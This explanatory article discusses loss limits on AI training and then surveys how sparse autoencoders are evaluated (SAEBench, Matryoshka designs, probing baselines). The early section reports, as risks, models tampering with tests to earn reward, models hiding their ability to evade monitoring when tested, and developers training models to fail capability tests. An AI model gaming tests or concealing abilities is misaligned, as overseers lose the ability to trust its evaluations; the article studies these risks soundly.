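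Kaplan also objects that developers could easily evade a limit by changing how they train or test a model so that its measured loss rises but its ability does not fall. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never outputs the letter Z. It has infinite perplexity on any text that contains a Z, but could otherwise be as capable as its developer likes. A less obvious method would be to make the model's probabilities more even without changing which token is most likely. Changes of this kind greatly altered perplexity but hardly affected word errors in the speech experiments by Zeineldeen and colleagues.

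Loss on private text is appealing as a measure of progress partly because it is hard to improve dishonestly. Under a limit, however, a developer would benefit from making the loss look worse, which is much easier. An outside evaluator with access to the weights could undo some of these tricks, for instance by rescaling the probabilities to minimize loss on a sample of text. The evaluator would find it harder to detect that a developer had deliberately left some kinds of text out of the training data. Capability tests have a similar problem, because a developer could train a model to fail them.

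The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to make a model behave in ways its developers do not intend. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments (simulated tasks with automatic rewards) and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A faulty environment might reward a model for tampering with a test to pass it, and the model may then do something similar elsewhere. A loss limit could therefore slow the growth of ability but make models harder to trust.

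Lorica adds a problem from Anthropic's reply. Companies could spend the waiting period finding better training methods, then apply them all at once when the limit was lifted. Loss might then drop as suddenly as it did after OpenAI's backlog.

These objections are strong against a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki proposed loss together with other measurements. Kaplan does not want to abandon loss either. He would track it alongside three other things:

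- the overall ability of models after all their training;
- their ability to evade monitoring;
- how much AI is speeding up AI research.

The first measure would have detected the improvement from GPT-4o to o3. The second is closer to the actual worry than loss or a general index, since a very capable model is less dangerous if people can reliably see what it is doing. The third is closest to what both companies want to control, which is AI improving itself faster than people can oversee it. Kaplan also suggests combining these measures with a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that developers wait for a period after training a leading model before using it to build a stronger one.

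All three are harder to measure than loss. A model that recognizes a test of its ability to evade monitoring might hide that ability. AI's contribution to research is difficult to isolate when people and agents work on the same projects. According to oaoage, Anthropic describes its own evidence as preliminary and circumstantial, and says there is not yet a solid science of alignment.

The companies would also need a way to compare their figures. Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and other developers, and to support outside evaluators who audit their work. For a common loss limit, an evaluator could run every company's base models on a private collection of text and report the results in bits per byte. Don't Worry About the Vase argues that companies should publish their losses even before such a comparison is possible, because how quickly each company's own models improve matters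 most at first. The published losses would be enough to detect another sharp change like OpenAI's in 2026, but not to set one numerical limit for every company.

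## How does the argument carry over to sparse autoencoders?

Kaplan wants developers to track how well models can evade monitoring. Evasion would be harder if people could read a model's internal activity as well as its output, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to make that activity readable. Researchers who build SAEs also have to choose between measuring loss and testing usefulness.

### Why researchers want readable parts

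As a model processes a token, each layer produces a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called an activation. Most of these numbers, or neurons, don't stand for a single concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A likely explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons, or direction in the space of possible activations. This can work because only a few concepts matter for any one token.

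Researchers could use a list of these directions to work out which concepts contributed to an answer, watch for a particular concept while the model runs, or change the model's behavior by strengthening or weakening a direction. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and found directions for the Golden Gate Bridge, security flaws in code, and deception. They warned that a direction for lying does not show that the model lies, because a model can know about lies without telling them.

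### How an SAE works

An SAE is a small network that researchers train on a large collection of a model's activations. It rewrites each activation x as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary, whose entries are called latents. This takes three steps:

1. The encoder computes a strength for every latent and sets negative values to zero.
2. Most of the strengths are now zero, which leaves a sparse code: a short list of active latents and their strengths.
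3. The decoder multiplies each active latent's direction by its strength and adds up the results. The sum is the reconstruction, x̂.

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, write the standard design as

f = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, f is the sparse code, and each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent. Training sets the two matrices and the two offsets, b_enc and b_dec.

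Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (3, 4), the offsets are zero, and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE could write the activation as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) or as 5 × (0.6, 0.8). Both are exact, but the single latent gives a simpler description. The training objective favors it by adding a penalty to the reconstruction error:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …)

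The penalty is 7λ for the version with two latents and 5λ for the version with one. A larger λ makes the code sparser.

The penalty adds up the latents' strengths instead of counting the active latents, because training needs a quantity that changes gradually. But it also makes the active latents too weak. If a single latent should have a strength of 1 and λ is 1, the objective at strength f is (1 − f)² + f, which is lowest when f is 1/2. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoid this with TopK, which keeps the k strongest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty.

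Neither objective measures whether people can understand the latents. Researchers check this afterward, for example by looking at the text that activates each one. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for Arabic script this way. Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active.

### The trade-off between sparsity and fidelity

L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. In the SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained, L0 was below 300, although the largest had about 34 million latents. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

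A higher L0 usually makes the reconstruction more accurate but gives people more latents to read for each token. Gao and colleagues measured this trade-off by training TopK SAEs on GPT-4's activations. For an SAE with n latents, of which k are active on each token, they fitted the formula

unexplained share = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k × ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The unexplained share is the squared error divided by the error from always guessing the average activation. The formula gives roughly these values:

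| Active latents per token | 1 million latents (%) | 16 million latents (%) | Unlimited latents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 36 | 30 | 20 |
| 64 | 31 | 26 | 19 |
| 128 | 28 | 23 | 18 |

Each column is a trade-off curve. Researchers typically present a new design as an improvement if its curve shows more accurate reconstruction of activations at the same L0. For example, Rajamanoharan and colleagues proposed a "gated" SAE, which computes separately which latents are active and how strong they are. It needed about half as many active latents as the standard design for similar fidelity.

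### Measuring fidelity by the model's loss

Squared error treats every part of an activation alike, but some errors may hardly affect what the model does. Researchers therefore also splice the reconstruction into the model and measure the loss. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a typical procedure, using 1,000 held-out sequences of 128 tokens. The testers run the model normally and record its loss. They run it again with the activation at one layer replaced by the SAE's reconstruction, and a third time with that activation replaced by zeros. The share of loss recovered is

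loss recovered = 1 − (loss with reconstruction − normal loss) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

Loss recovered is 100% for a perfect reconstruction and 0% for an SAE that always outputs zeros. Suppose the model's normal loss is 3.0 nats, and it rises to 3.3 with the reconstruction and 12.0 with zeros. Then the loss recovered is 1 − 0.3/9.0, or 96.7%.

Despite that seemingly near-perfect score, an increase of 0.3 nats raises perplexity by 35%, from about 20 to 27. Gao and colleagues object that replacing the activation with zeros does so much damage that even a very poor reconstruction can score well. The layers they studied pass on nearly everything the model has computed so far, so zeroing the activation there removes almost all the information that later layers use.

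They propose comparing the spliced model with smaller models instead, by finding what fraction of the original model's pretraining computation a model in the same family would need to match the spliced model's loss. Suppose the family's loss can't fall below 2.0, and the excess over 2.0 is proportional to C^−0.15, where C is computation. The example SAE raises the excess from 1.0 to 1.3. A model with an excess of 1.3 needs only 1.3^(−1/0.15), or about 0.17, times as much computation as the original, so this SAE undoes the benefit of 83% of the pretraining computation even though it recovers 96.7% of the loss.

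Gao and colleagues' SAE of 16 million latents scored 98.2% on loss recovered, but inserting it into GPT-4 raised the loss to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. GPT-4 with an SAE inserted may fail at different things from a smaller model with the same loss, so the 10% figure doesn't show what share of GPT-4's abilities the SAE preserved.

The comparison also requires the losses of several models from one family, which outsiders often lack. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports enough figures for a rough version with the open Pythia models. Splicing one SAE into one layer of Pythia-6.9B raised its loss from 2.967 to 3.205, slightly worse than the 3.190 of the unmodified Pythia-1.4B, which is about a fifth of the size. If replacing the activations with zeros had raised the loss to 12, loss recovered would still have been 97.4%. Pythia-6.9B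 was the worst case among nine models, and in the other eight the SAE added between 0.08 and 0.18 nats.

Another remedy is a less damaging baseline. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) replaces the activation with the average activation instead of zeros, because zeros are unlike anything the later layers normally receive. If the average gave a loss of 7.0 in the example, the same SAE would score 92.5% instead of 96.7%. This spreads the scores out more, but they can't be compared with scores that use zeros.

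Many researchers still use zeros as the baseline, which can make good SAEs hard to tell apart. In *C²R* (2026), which tests a way to make latents more consistent, every type of SAE except one recovered all of the loss at every sparsity tested. Reporting the raw increase in loss avoids having to choose a baseline, but the increase is hard to interpret without a comparison such as the one between the Pythia models.

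### What the reconstruction leaves out

In Gao and colleagues' formula, some error remains even with unlimited latents. They suggested that activations may contain something other than a sparse set of directions, such as unstructured noise. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined what SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models fail to reconstruct. For each token, they calculated the error, x − x̂, and tried to predict it from the activation with a linear formula.

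The formula typically predicted about half of the variation in the error from the activation, and over 90% of the variation in the error's size, so the error was not just noise unrelated to the activation. Larger SAEs also mostly did poorly on the same tokens as smaller ones.

Engels and colleagues then divided the error into the part they could predict linearly and the remainder. As SAEs got wider, the predictable part shrank, which suggests that it included concepts the smaller SAEs had not learned. The remainder stayed about the same size in the middle layers at a fixed L0. They also trained a new SAE on each part. The one trained on the remainder reconstructed its input less accurately, and its latents were about 5 percentage points less interpretable on an automated test. The remainder may therefore not consist of missing concepts, in which case wider SAEs would not remove it.

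The remainder still contributes to the model's performance. When Engels and colleagues added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the model's loss improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part. A better method of choosing latents for a fixed dictionary reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5%, but hardly affected the remainder.

Sometimes a single direction accounts for much of the increase in loss an SAE causes. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* removed the direction in which activations varied most before applying the SAE and restored it afterward. In Qwen-2.5-7B, this cut the increase in loss by 44%, from 0.115 to 0.065 nats. In the other eight models, the reduction was at most 11%.

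Loss recovered does not show which concepts an SAE has missed. Suppose an SAE failed to capture anything specific to Arabic script, and the model's loss on those tokens rose by one nat. Because they make up 0.13% of tokens, the average loss would rise by 0.0013 nats. With the losses in the earlier example, loss recovered would fall by less than 0.02 percentage points. An SAE could miss a rare but dangerous concept in the same way, and someone using it to monitor a model would not be able to tell from the score.

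### The argument in premises

The case for testing SAEs in use has the same structure as the case for testing language models in use:

1. Researchers train the component to improve a quantity they chose because it is convenient.
2. They want the component for something else.
3. A small gain in that quantity need not bring a gain in use.
4. They should therefore test the component in use.

The first two premises are even clearer for SAEs than for language models. People use a language model's predictions to generate text, so its training objective is close to at least part of its purpose. Nobody needs an SAE's reconstruction, because anyone who can run the SAE already has the original activation. People want the latents, and Gao and colleagues say the goal is to find ones useful for applications. Even good latents may not be enough. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson and colleagues,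 2025) points out that standard SAEs separate the concepts a model represents but are not designed to show how it computes one from another.

Early evidence for the third premise came from an experiment by Jermyn and others, recounted by Cunningham and Conerly. They replaced the usual sparsity penalty with one based on a different function. This improved the trade-off between L0 and squared error but made the latents significantly less interpretable, much as better prediction had gone with less understandable topics in "Reading Tea Leaves". In *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for SAEs, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) call the trade-off curve necessary but not sufficient for evaluating SAEs.

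Preserving the model's loss is necessary for a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to be useful, though not sufficient. If an SAE leaves out much of what the model uses, people who read its latents will misunderstand the model, however clear each latent is. Bricken and colleagues therefore required a useful decomposition to explain a significant part of the layer's effect on loss. They also required that people be able to interpret what activates each latent and what it does.

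### Where the analogy strains

A language model with the lowest possible loss would assign text its true probabilities, so it would at least be an ideal predictor. Perfect reconstruction does not similarly guarantee that an SAE is useful for interpretation. With an unlimited dictionary, an SAE could have a separate latent for every possible activation. It would reconstruct every activation perfectly with an L0 of 1, but its latents would only list the activations without showing how they are related.

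Realistic dictionaries can have a similar problem. Suppose concept B is present 80% of the time when concept A is, both have a strength of 1, and their directions are at right angles. If the SAE can use only one latent, a latent for A alone leaves an average squared error of 0.8. A latent that represents A plus 0.8 of B reduces this error to 0.16, but it mixes two concepts.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, showed this with artificial activations built from 50 known concepts, of which 11 were present on average. When they limited SAEs to five active latents, a dictionary of the correct concepts had a squared error of 4.88, while a trained SAE whose latents mixed several concepts had an error of 2.73. A researcher using the trade-off curve would therefore have rejected the correct dictionary. When they allowed 11 active latents, training found the correct concepts.

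They believe most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0. But the experiment assumes that every concept is a fixed direction, which may not be true of real models. It still shows that squared error can favor the wrong latents even when a correct dictionary exists.

An SAE can reconstruct well even when it can't learn its directions freely. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary SAEs with versions that start from random directions and can adjust them only slightly. When these restricted versions were spliced into the model, its loss was close to its loss with fully trained SAEs of the standard design, and sometimes lower.

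The argument carries over least well in its recommendation to test a model on its intended use, because nobody has a verified list of the concepts inside a real model. Researchers therefore can't check directly whether a latent is one of the concepts the model uses, as a programmer can check whether generated code works. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives this as the reason for relying on many indirect measures. Bricken and colleagues searched for a single metric that could serve the same purpose as test loss, but their main candidate generally did not correlate with how interpretable the latents seemed.

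Researchers don't fully agree on what it means for a latent to stand for one thing. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists several criteria, such as having a short description, playing a single causal role or being impossible to split into smaller parts. A latent can meet one of these criteria without meeting another.

Tests of readability can also mislead. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that responded to "stop" only at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". An explanation that predicted activity on every "stop" still received a high score, because the scoring method gave too little weight to false alarms. Specific practical tasks, such as removing a model's knowledge of a subject, are easier to score, but they involve only a small part of the dictionary.

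Most SAEs are trained on squared error, so the language model's loss also has a different role here. Measuring that loss with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the original activations is already one step closer to testing the SAE in use, and Gao and colleagues call the result "downstream loss". It can disagree with squared error. For example, at the same squared error, their TopK SAEs raised the model's loss less than other designs did. When they allowed many more active latents than an SAE had used in training, squared error got substantially worse, but the model's loss was affected less.

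Gao and colleagues also measured loss in a way that depends on readability. They explained each latent with simple token patterns, used these to predict when the latent would be active, and built the reconstruction from the predictions. The resulting loss is low only if the explanations are accurate and the latents capture what the model needs. On GPT-2 small, larger and sparser SAEs did better on this test. But token patterns can describe only simple latents, so a poor score may reflect the explanations rather than the SAE.

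## Do loss-based scores pick out the better sparse autoencoder?

Researchers usually compare SAEs to choose a design, a dictionary size or a level of sparsity. Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench partly to test whether the trade-off between L0 and fidelity is a good guide to that choice. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and of the much smaller Pythia-160M. The SAEs had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, with L0 from 20 to 1,000. The team trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so the training data cannot explain differences in scores.

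### What SAEBench measures

One of SAEBench's eight measures is loss recovered. The other seven are closer to what people want SAEs for:

- Automated interpretability tests whether a latent has a usable description. A language model writes one after reading passages that activate the latent. A judge model then sees only the description and 14 new passages, and predicts which of them activate it.
- Sparse probing uses 35 yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a review is positive. For each question, the tester finds the latent whose average activity differs most between the two answers, trains a simple classifier on that latent alone and measures its accuracy.
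- Feature absorption measures how often a latent for a general concept fails to respond to particular cases of it.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. The tester sets the latents most associated with gender to zero and measures how much better the classifier then identifies professions.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses a separate classifier for each of several classes. The tester sets the latents most relevant to one class to zero and checks whether only that class's classifier gets worse.
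- RAVEL tests whether an SAE separates attributes of the same thing. The tester copies the strengths of some latents from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still says that its people speak French.
- Unlearning forces latents that respond to biology texts to negative values. The score depends on how far accuracy falls on questions about dangerous biology while accuracy on unrelated subjects stays above 99%, counting only questions the model could answer before.

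SCR is a share of the possible improvement:

SCR = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (best possible accuracy − accuracy before)

The best possible accuracy is that of a classifier trained directly on the professions. If accuracy rises from 60% for the biased classifier to 70% after removal, and the direct classifier reaches 95%, the score is 10/35, or 0.29.

### The designs that lead on each measure

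At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK, a version of TopK that lets the number of active latents vary from token to token, had the best trade-off between sparsity and fidelity. TopK came next, followed by JumpReLU (which learns a threshold for each latent), gated SAEs, Matryoshka SAEs and P-anneal (which changes the sparsity penalty during training). The standard design came last. At an L0 between 100 and 500, most designs were about equally good.

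Matryoshka SAEs ranked fifth on fidelity, but they led on five of the eight measures (absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP) at typical L0 values of 40 to 200. The standard design ranked last on fidelity and also did worst on absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. However, it had the best sparse probing scores of any design when it had 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200.

Fidelity is also a poor guide to dictionary size. Loss recovered and automated interpretability generally rose as dictionaries grew, but absorption got worse, and so did SCR for most designs. Karvonen and colleagues saw the same pattern in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs with up to a million latents. A researcher who chose by loss recovered would pick the largest dictionary, which might be the least suitable for isolating a concept.

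These results come mainly from Gemma 2 2B. On Pythia-160M, Matryoshka SAEs had no advantage on SCR. Karvonen and colleagues think the smaller model may represent concepts such as professions too weakly for the test to work.

### Feature absorption and Matryoshka SAEs

Absorption helps explain why better fidelity can come with less useful latents. Suppose the activation for text about pigs combines a "mammal" direction and a "pig" direction, which are at right angles and each have a strength of 1. An SAE with one latent for each direction must use both latents, for a standard sparsity penalty of 2λ. But if the pig latent points halfway between the two directions, it can reconstruct the activation alone with a strength of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The mammal latent can then stay inactive whenever the text is about pigs.

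The reconstruction is exact in both cases, so the model's loss is the same. Absorption also lowers L0, which makes the SAE look better on the trade-off curve. But anyone who used the mammal latent to find texts about mammals would miss those about pigs. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) shows a real case in a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one that responded to words for girls and women, including names. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own latent.

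Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, discourage this by training several dictionaries inside one another. Their training loss adds up the errors of all of them:

Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents alone. In the main experiment, m was 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. If the mammal latent is among the first 2,048 and the pig latent is not, the smallest dictionary has to reconstruct texts about pigs without the pig latent, so the mammal latent has to keep responding to those texts.

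Bussmann and colleagues compared this design with BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B at an L0 of 40. They measured absorption with latents for the first letter of a word, since it is easy to check whether a word starts with S:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained (%) | 72 | 70 |
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Average latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |

BatchTopK has a slightly lower squared error than the Matryoshka SAE, even though its absorption rate is almost ten times as high. The model's loss is less misleading, because the two designs had similar losses at larger values of L0. But a researcher looking only at the loss would have had no reason to prefer the Matryoshka SAE, especially since it took about 50% longer to train.

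*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting does not guarantee that separate training runs will learn the same useful latents.

### Lowering the loss of the same SAE

Comparisons between SAE designs change several things at once. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) provides a cleaner test. It briefly trains existing SAEs to disturb the model's predictions less, then measures what else changes.

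The method comes from end-to-end SAEs, which Braun and others introduced in 2024. These SAEs learn both to reproduce the activation and to preserve the model's output. To preserve the output, they minimize the divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with the original activation and those with the reconstruction. They reach a lower loss at the same L0, but training takes about four times as much computation because every step has to run the rest of the model.

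Karvonen used ordinary training for most of the run and a combined objective for only the last 25 million tokens:

½ × (‖x − x̂‖² + α × KL)

KL is the divergence between the two sets of probabilities. The program resets α at every step so that both terms have equal weight. This short final stage reduced the increase in the model's loss by 20% to 50%. For example, an SAE that had raised the loss by 0.3 nats would now raise it by 0.15 to 0.24.

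Karvonen fine-tuned SAEs from the SAEBench collection for 15 million tokens, which greatly improved the model's loss but had mixed effects on the SAEBench scores. If loss were a good guide to usefulness, most of these scores should have risen. SAEs with the standard design improved substantially on sparse probing and RAVEL but got worse on SCR. TopK SAEs showed smaller and less consistent changes, with gains on SCR and TPP and declines on RAVEL and unlearning.

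One likely reason is that the loss can fall without the SAE's learned concepts changing much. A rank-2 adapter, a very restricted adjustment to the SAE's weights, achieved more than half of the reduction in loss. Much of the extra loss therefore seems to come from an error that is easy to correct.

SAEs trained end to end from the start had about the same loss as the fine-tuned ones but scored notably lower on RAVEL, absorption, SCR and TPP. Karvonen suggests that training on consecutive tokens, which end-to-end training requires, may have harmed them. Larger batches should reduce that problem, but they made little difference when Karvonen tried them for fine-tuning. The experiment also can't rule out that end-to-end SAEs describe the model's computation more faithfully, and that SAEBench favors concepts that are tidier than the ones the model uses.

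### Tests with known answers

Researchers have no verified list of a language model's concepts, so some test SAEs in settings where they know at least some of the concepts an SAE should find. In 2024, Karvonen, Wright and others used models trained on chess and Othello games. They knew the board position, so they could check whether latents corresponded to it.

Makelov and others (2024) tested SAEs on a grammatical task in which GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence such as "After Ann and Tom arrived, Tom gave the keys to" with the right name. Earlier research had worked out how GPT-2 does this, so they could use labels for the relevant information to build a supervised dictionary and compare SAEs with it. Such tests need detailed knowledge of the task, which researchers lack for most of what language models do.

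In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built synthetic activations, so they knew which concepts each one contained. They represented 16,384 concepts as directions in a 768-dimensional space. Some concepts occur only when a more general one does, as "dog" implies "animal", and some tend to occur together. Each activation contains 34 concepts on average. They then trained SAEs with only 4,096 latents, because an SAE for a real model probably also has fewer latents than the model has concepts.

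Each SAE received two scores. The first measured how closely the directions of its latents agreed with those of the planted concepts they were matched to. The second measured whether each latent was active when its concept was present. Matryoshka SAEs generally did best on both scores, even though they explained relatively little of the variance.

Matching pursuit SAEs showed the opposite pattern, explaining the most variance but recovering the concepts poorly. They choose latents one at a time, each time taking the one that best fits what the earlier ones left unexplained. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the same concepts into fewer dimensions, so that their directions overlapped more, these SAEs explained even more of the variance and recovered the concepts even less well. They were apparently fitting accidental overlaps between directions.

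This supports the Matryoshka results on real models, but only for squared error, because the data do not come from a language model and there is no next-token loss to measure. The planted hierarchy might seem to favor a nested design, but the overall pattern held when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied its depth.

### How reliable are the alternatives?

The SAEBench measures are proxies too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), an audit of six of them, two fail badly.

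Chanin first scored the same public SAE five times with different random seeds. The standard deviations show how far apart two SAEs must be for a single run of each to distinguish them with 95% confidence:

| Measure | Mean score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, overall score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
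| Sparse probing, one latent, original 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents set to zero | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents set to zero | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For TPP, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score itself. The automated interpretability score is less impressive than it looks, because a judge that always answered "inactive" would be right about 71% of the time: ten of the 14 passages it sees are random, and most latents are inactive on most text.

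Chanin then checked the measures against the planted concepts, using 35 trained SAEs and a perfect one built from the concepts. Sparse probing correlated reasonably well with how closely an SAE's directions matched the concepts, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 for concepts that the SAEs had room to learn at least in part. With 10 latents set to zero, TPP had a correlation of −0.03, and SCR gave the perfect SAE a lower score than 11 of the trained ones. With 500 latents set to zero, SCR's correlation was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score lower. At that setting, TPP and SCR scores also fell over the course of training on Gemma 2 2B, which would imply that training makes SAEs worse.

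These faults weaken part of the evidence against loss-based scores. SCR and TPP are two of the five measures on which Matryoshka SAEs led, and they produced much of the mixed result in Karvonen's fine-tuning test. Without them, fine-tuning appears to help the standard design, which improved on both sparse probing and RAVEL. But TopK SAEs got worse on RAVEL as their loss fell, and Matryoshka SAEs still lead on absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing.

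The audit also found that fidelity measures have the advantage of being steady. Chanin trained four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs with three random seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores separated the four versions with confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. The average rank correlation between SAEBench measures was 0.44 for very different SAEs but only 0.08 for similar ones. Squared error may therefore be the only score precise enough to show the effect of a small design change, even though it may not show whether the latents became more useful.

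### SAEs for models that have learned nothing

If an interpretability score shows what a model has learned, it should be low for a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the original models and on versions with randomized weights. As a further control, they gave the trained models a new random vector for each token, even when the same token was repeated.

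The interpretability test had a language model describe each latent and then judge, from the description, whether highlighted words activated it. For the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider for the smallest models.

A random transformer still receives the same vector each time a given word occurs, and its layers preserve much of that pattern. An SAE can therefore learn a latent that responds to a single word, and such a latent is easy to describe. To check this, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each latent's activity across tokens. The entropy is low if the latent responds to only a few tokens. In trained models, it rose in later layers, as one would expect if the latents became more abstract. In random transformers, it tended to stay low.

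So a high score shows that a description predicts when a latent is active, but not that the latent reflects anything the model learned. Researchers can make the score more informative by reporting it next to the score for a randomized model. Heap and colleagues stress that their result does not mean SAEs find nothing of interest in trained models.

Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Pythia-1B. The trained model's SAEs scored only slightly higher on automated interpretability but much higher on sparse probing and SCR. Measures based on labeled concepts may therefore depend more on what the model has learned. But even sparse probing can fail to distinguish a trained SAE from a mostly random one when both are applied to a trained model. Chanin reports that in "Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders", SAEs with nearly random directions matched fully trained ones on automated interpretability,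 sparse probing and causal editing.

Loss recovered does not help compare trained and random models, because a random model predicts text so badly that its loss is high whether it uses the original activations or the reconstructions.

### Choosing an SAE for a purpose

Which SAE is best depends partly on its use. In SAEBench, a low L0 often made latents easier for people to interpret, while a high L0 improved RAVEL and TPP scores and reduced absorption. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise. They advise against combining the measures into one score because any choice of weights would be arbitrary.

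The model's loss matters directly for some purposes, such as tracing how latents contribute to an answer. Researchers doing this have to treat whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct as one extra contributor. According to Karvonen, this error is often among the largest contributors, and no one can interpret it. Reducing it makes the explanation more complete, even if sparse probing scores don't improve.

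Papers in 2026 still report loss recovered, usually with other measures. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* tests a way to save memory by allowing each latent's direction to use only a few of the activation's dimensions. On Pythia-70M, where activations have 512 dimensions, two language models also rated how coherent the latents were, from 1 to 5:

| Dimensions used by each latent | Loss recovered (%) | Coherence |
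|---|---|---|
| 512 (ordinary SAE) | 94.7 | 3.59 |
| 200 | 90.2 | 3.72 |
| 7 | 81.7 | 2.83 |

The latents were clearly less coherent with the drop to 81.7%, but not with the drop to 90.2%. Only 25 latents were rated for each design, however, so the difference between 3.59 and 3.72 could easily be chance.

Loss recovered is most useful for detecting an SAE that has failed outright. At a later layer of the same model, even the ordinary SAE had a negative score, meaning its reconstructions damaged the model's predictions more than replacing the activations with zeros did. The latents of such an SAE would be a poor guide to what the model computes at that layer, however readable they were.

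## Do sparse autoencoders help with real tasks more than simpler methods?

SAEBench can show which SAE does best at a task, but the best SAE may still do worse than a method that needs no SAE. Training an SAE for a large model is expensive, so it is worth doing only if the SAE beats the alternatives or can do something they can't. A test of whether SAEs are useful therefore needs a strong baseline, meaning the best result people can get without an SAE.

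Most such tests have used two tasks. In detection, the tester wants to know whether a text involves a particular concept. The usual baseline is a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. In steering, the tester changes a model's activations while it writes so that its output expresses a chosen concept. If x is an activation and w is a direction for the concept, then

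detection score = w · x

steered activation = x + α × w

where α sets the strength. A linear probe learns w from labeled examples. An SAE offers thousands of candidate directions without any labels, but someone has to find the right one.

### Detecting concepts in 113 datasets

Researchers had good reason to expect SAEs to help with detection. An activation in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers, so a probe trained on a few dozen examples can find many patterns that fit those examples only by chance. If an SAE already has a latent for the concept, the probe needs only a few latents and is less likely to overfit.

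Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on the front page. They ran Gemma 2 9B on each text and took the activation at the last token. They trained classifiers, called SAE probes, on 16 or 128 latents chosen as in SAEBench's sparse probing. Five baseline methods, including an ordinary linear probe and a small neural network, used the original activation. The score was the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

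When many SAE probes are tried, one will usually look good by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore chose a method for each task without using the test results. They picked whichever method did best on validation data and scored it on new examples, first with only the baselines available and then with SAE probes added. With plenty of balanced data, they ended up choosing an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score was slightly lower than with the baselines alone. Adding SAE probes can lower the score because one may do best on the validation data by chance.

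They then made the tasks harder in ways that should have favored SAEs. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half of the training labels. SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement at any setting.

In eight other tasks, the test texts differed in kind from the training texts, and SAE probes often did worse than the linear probe. One task was to recognize the phrase "living room". A single latent that seemed to represent the concept of a living room had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on their French translations, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

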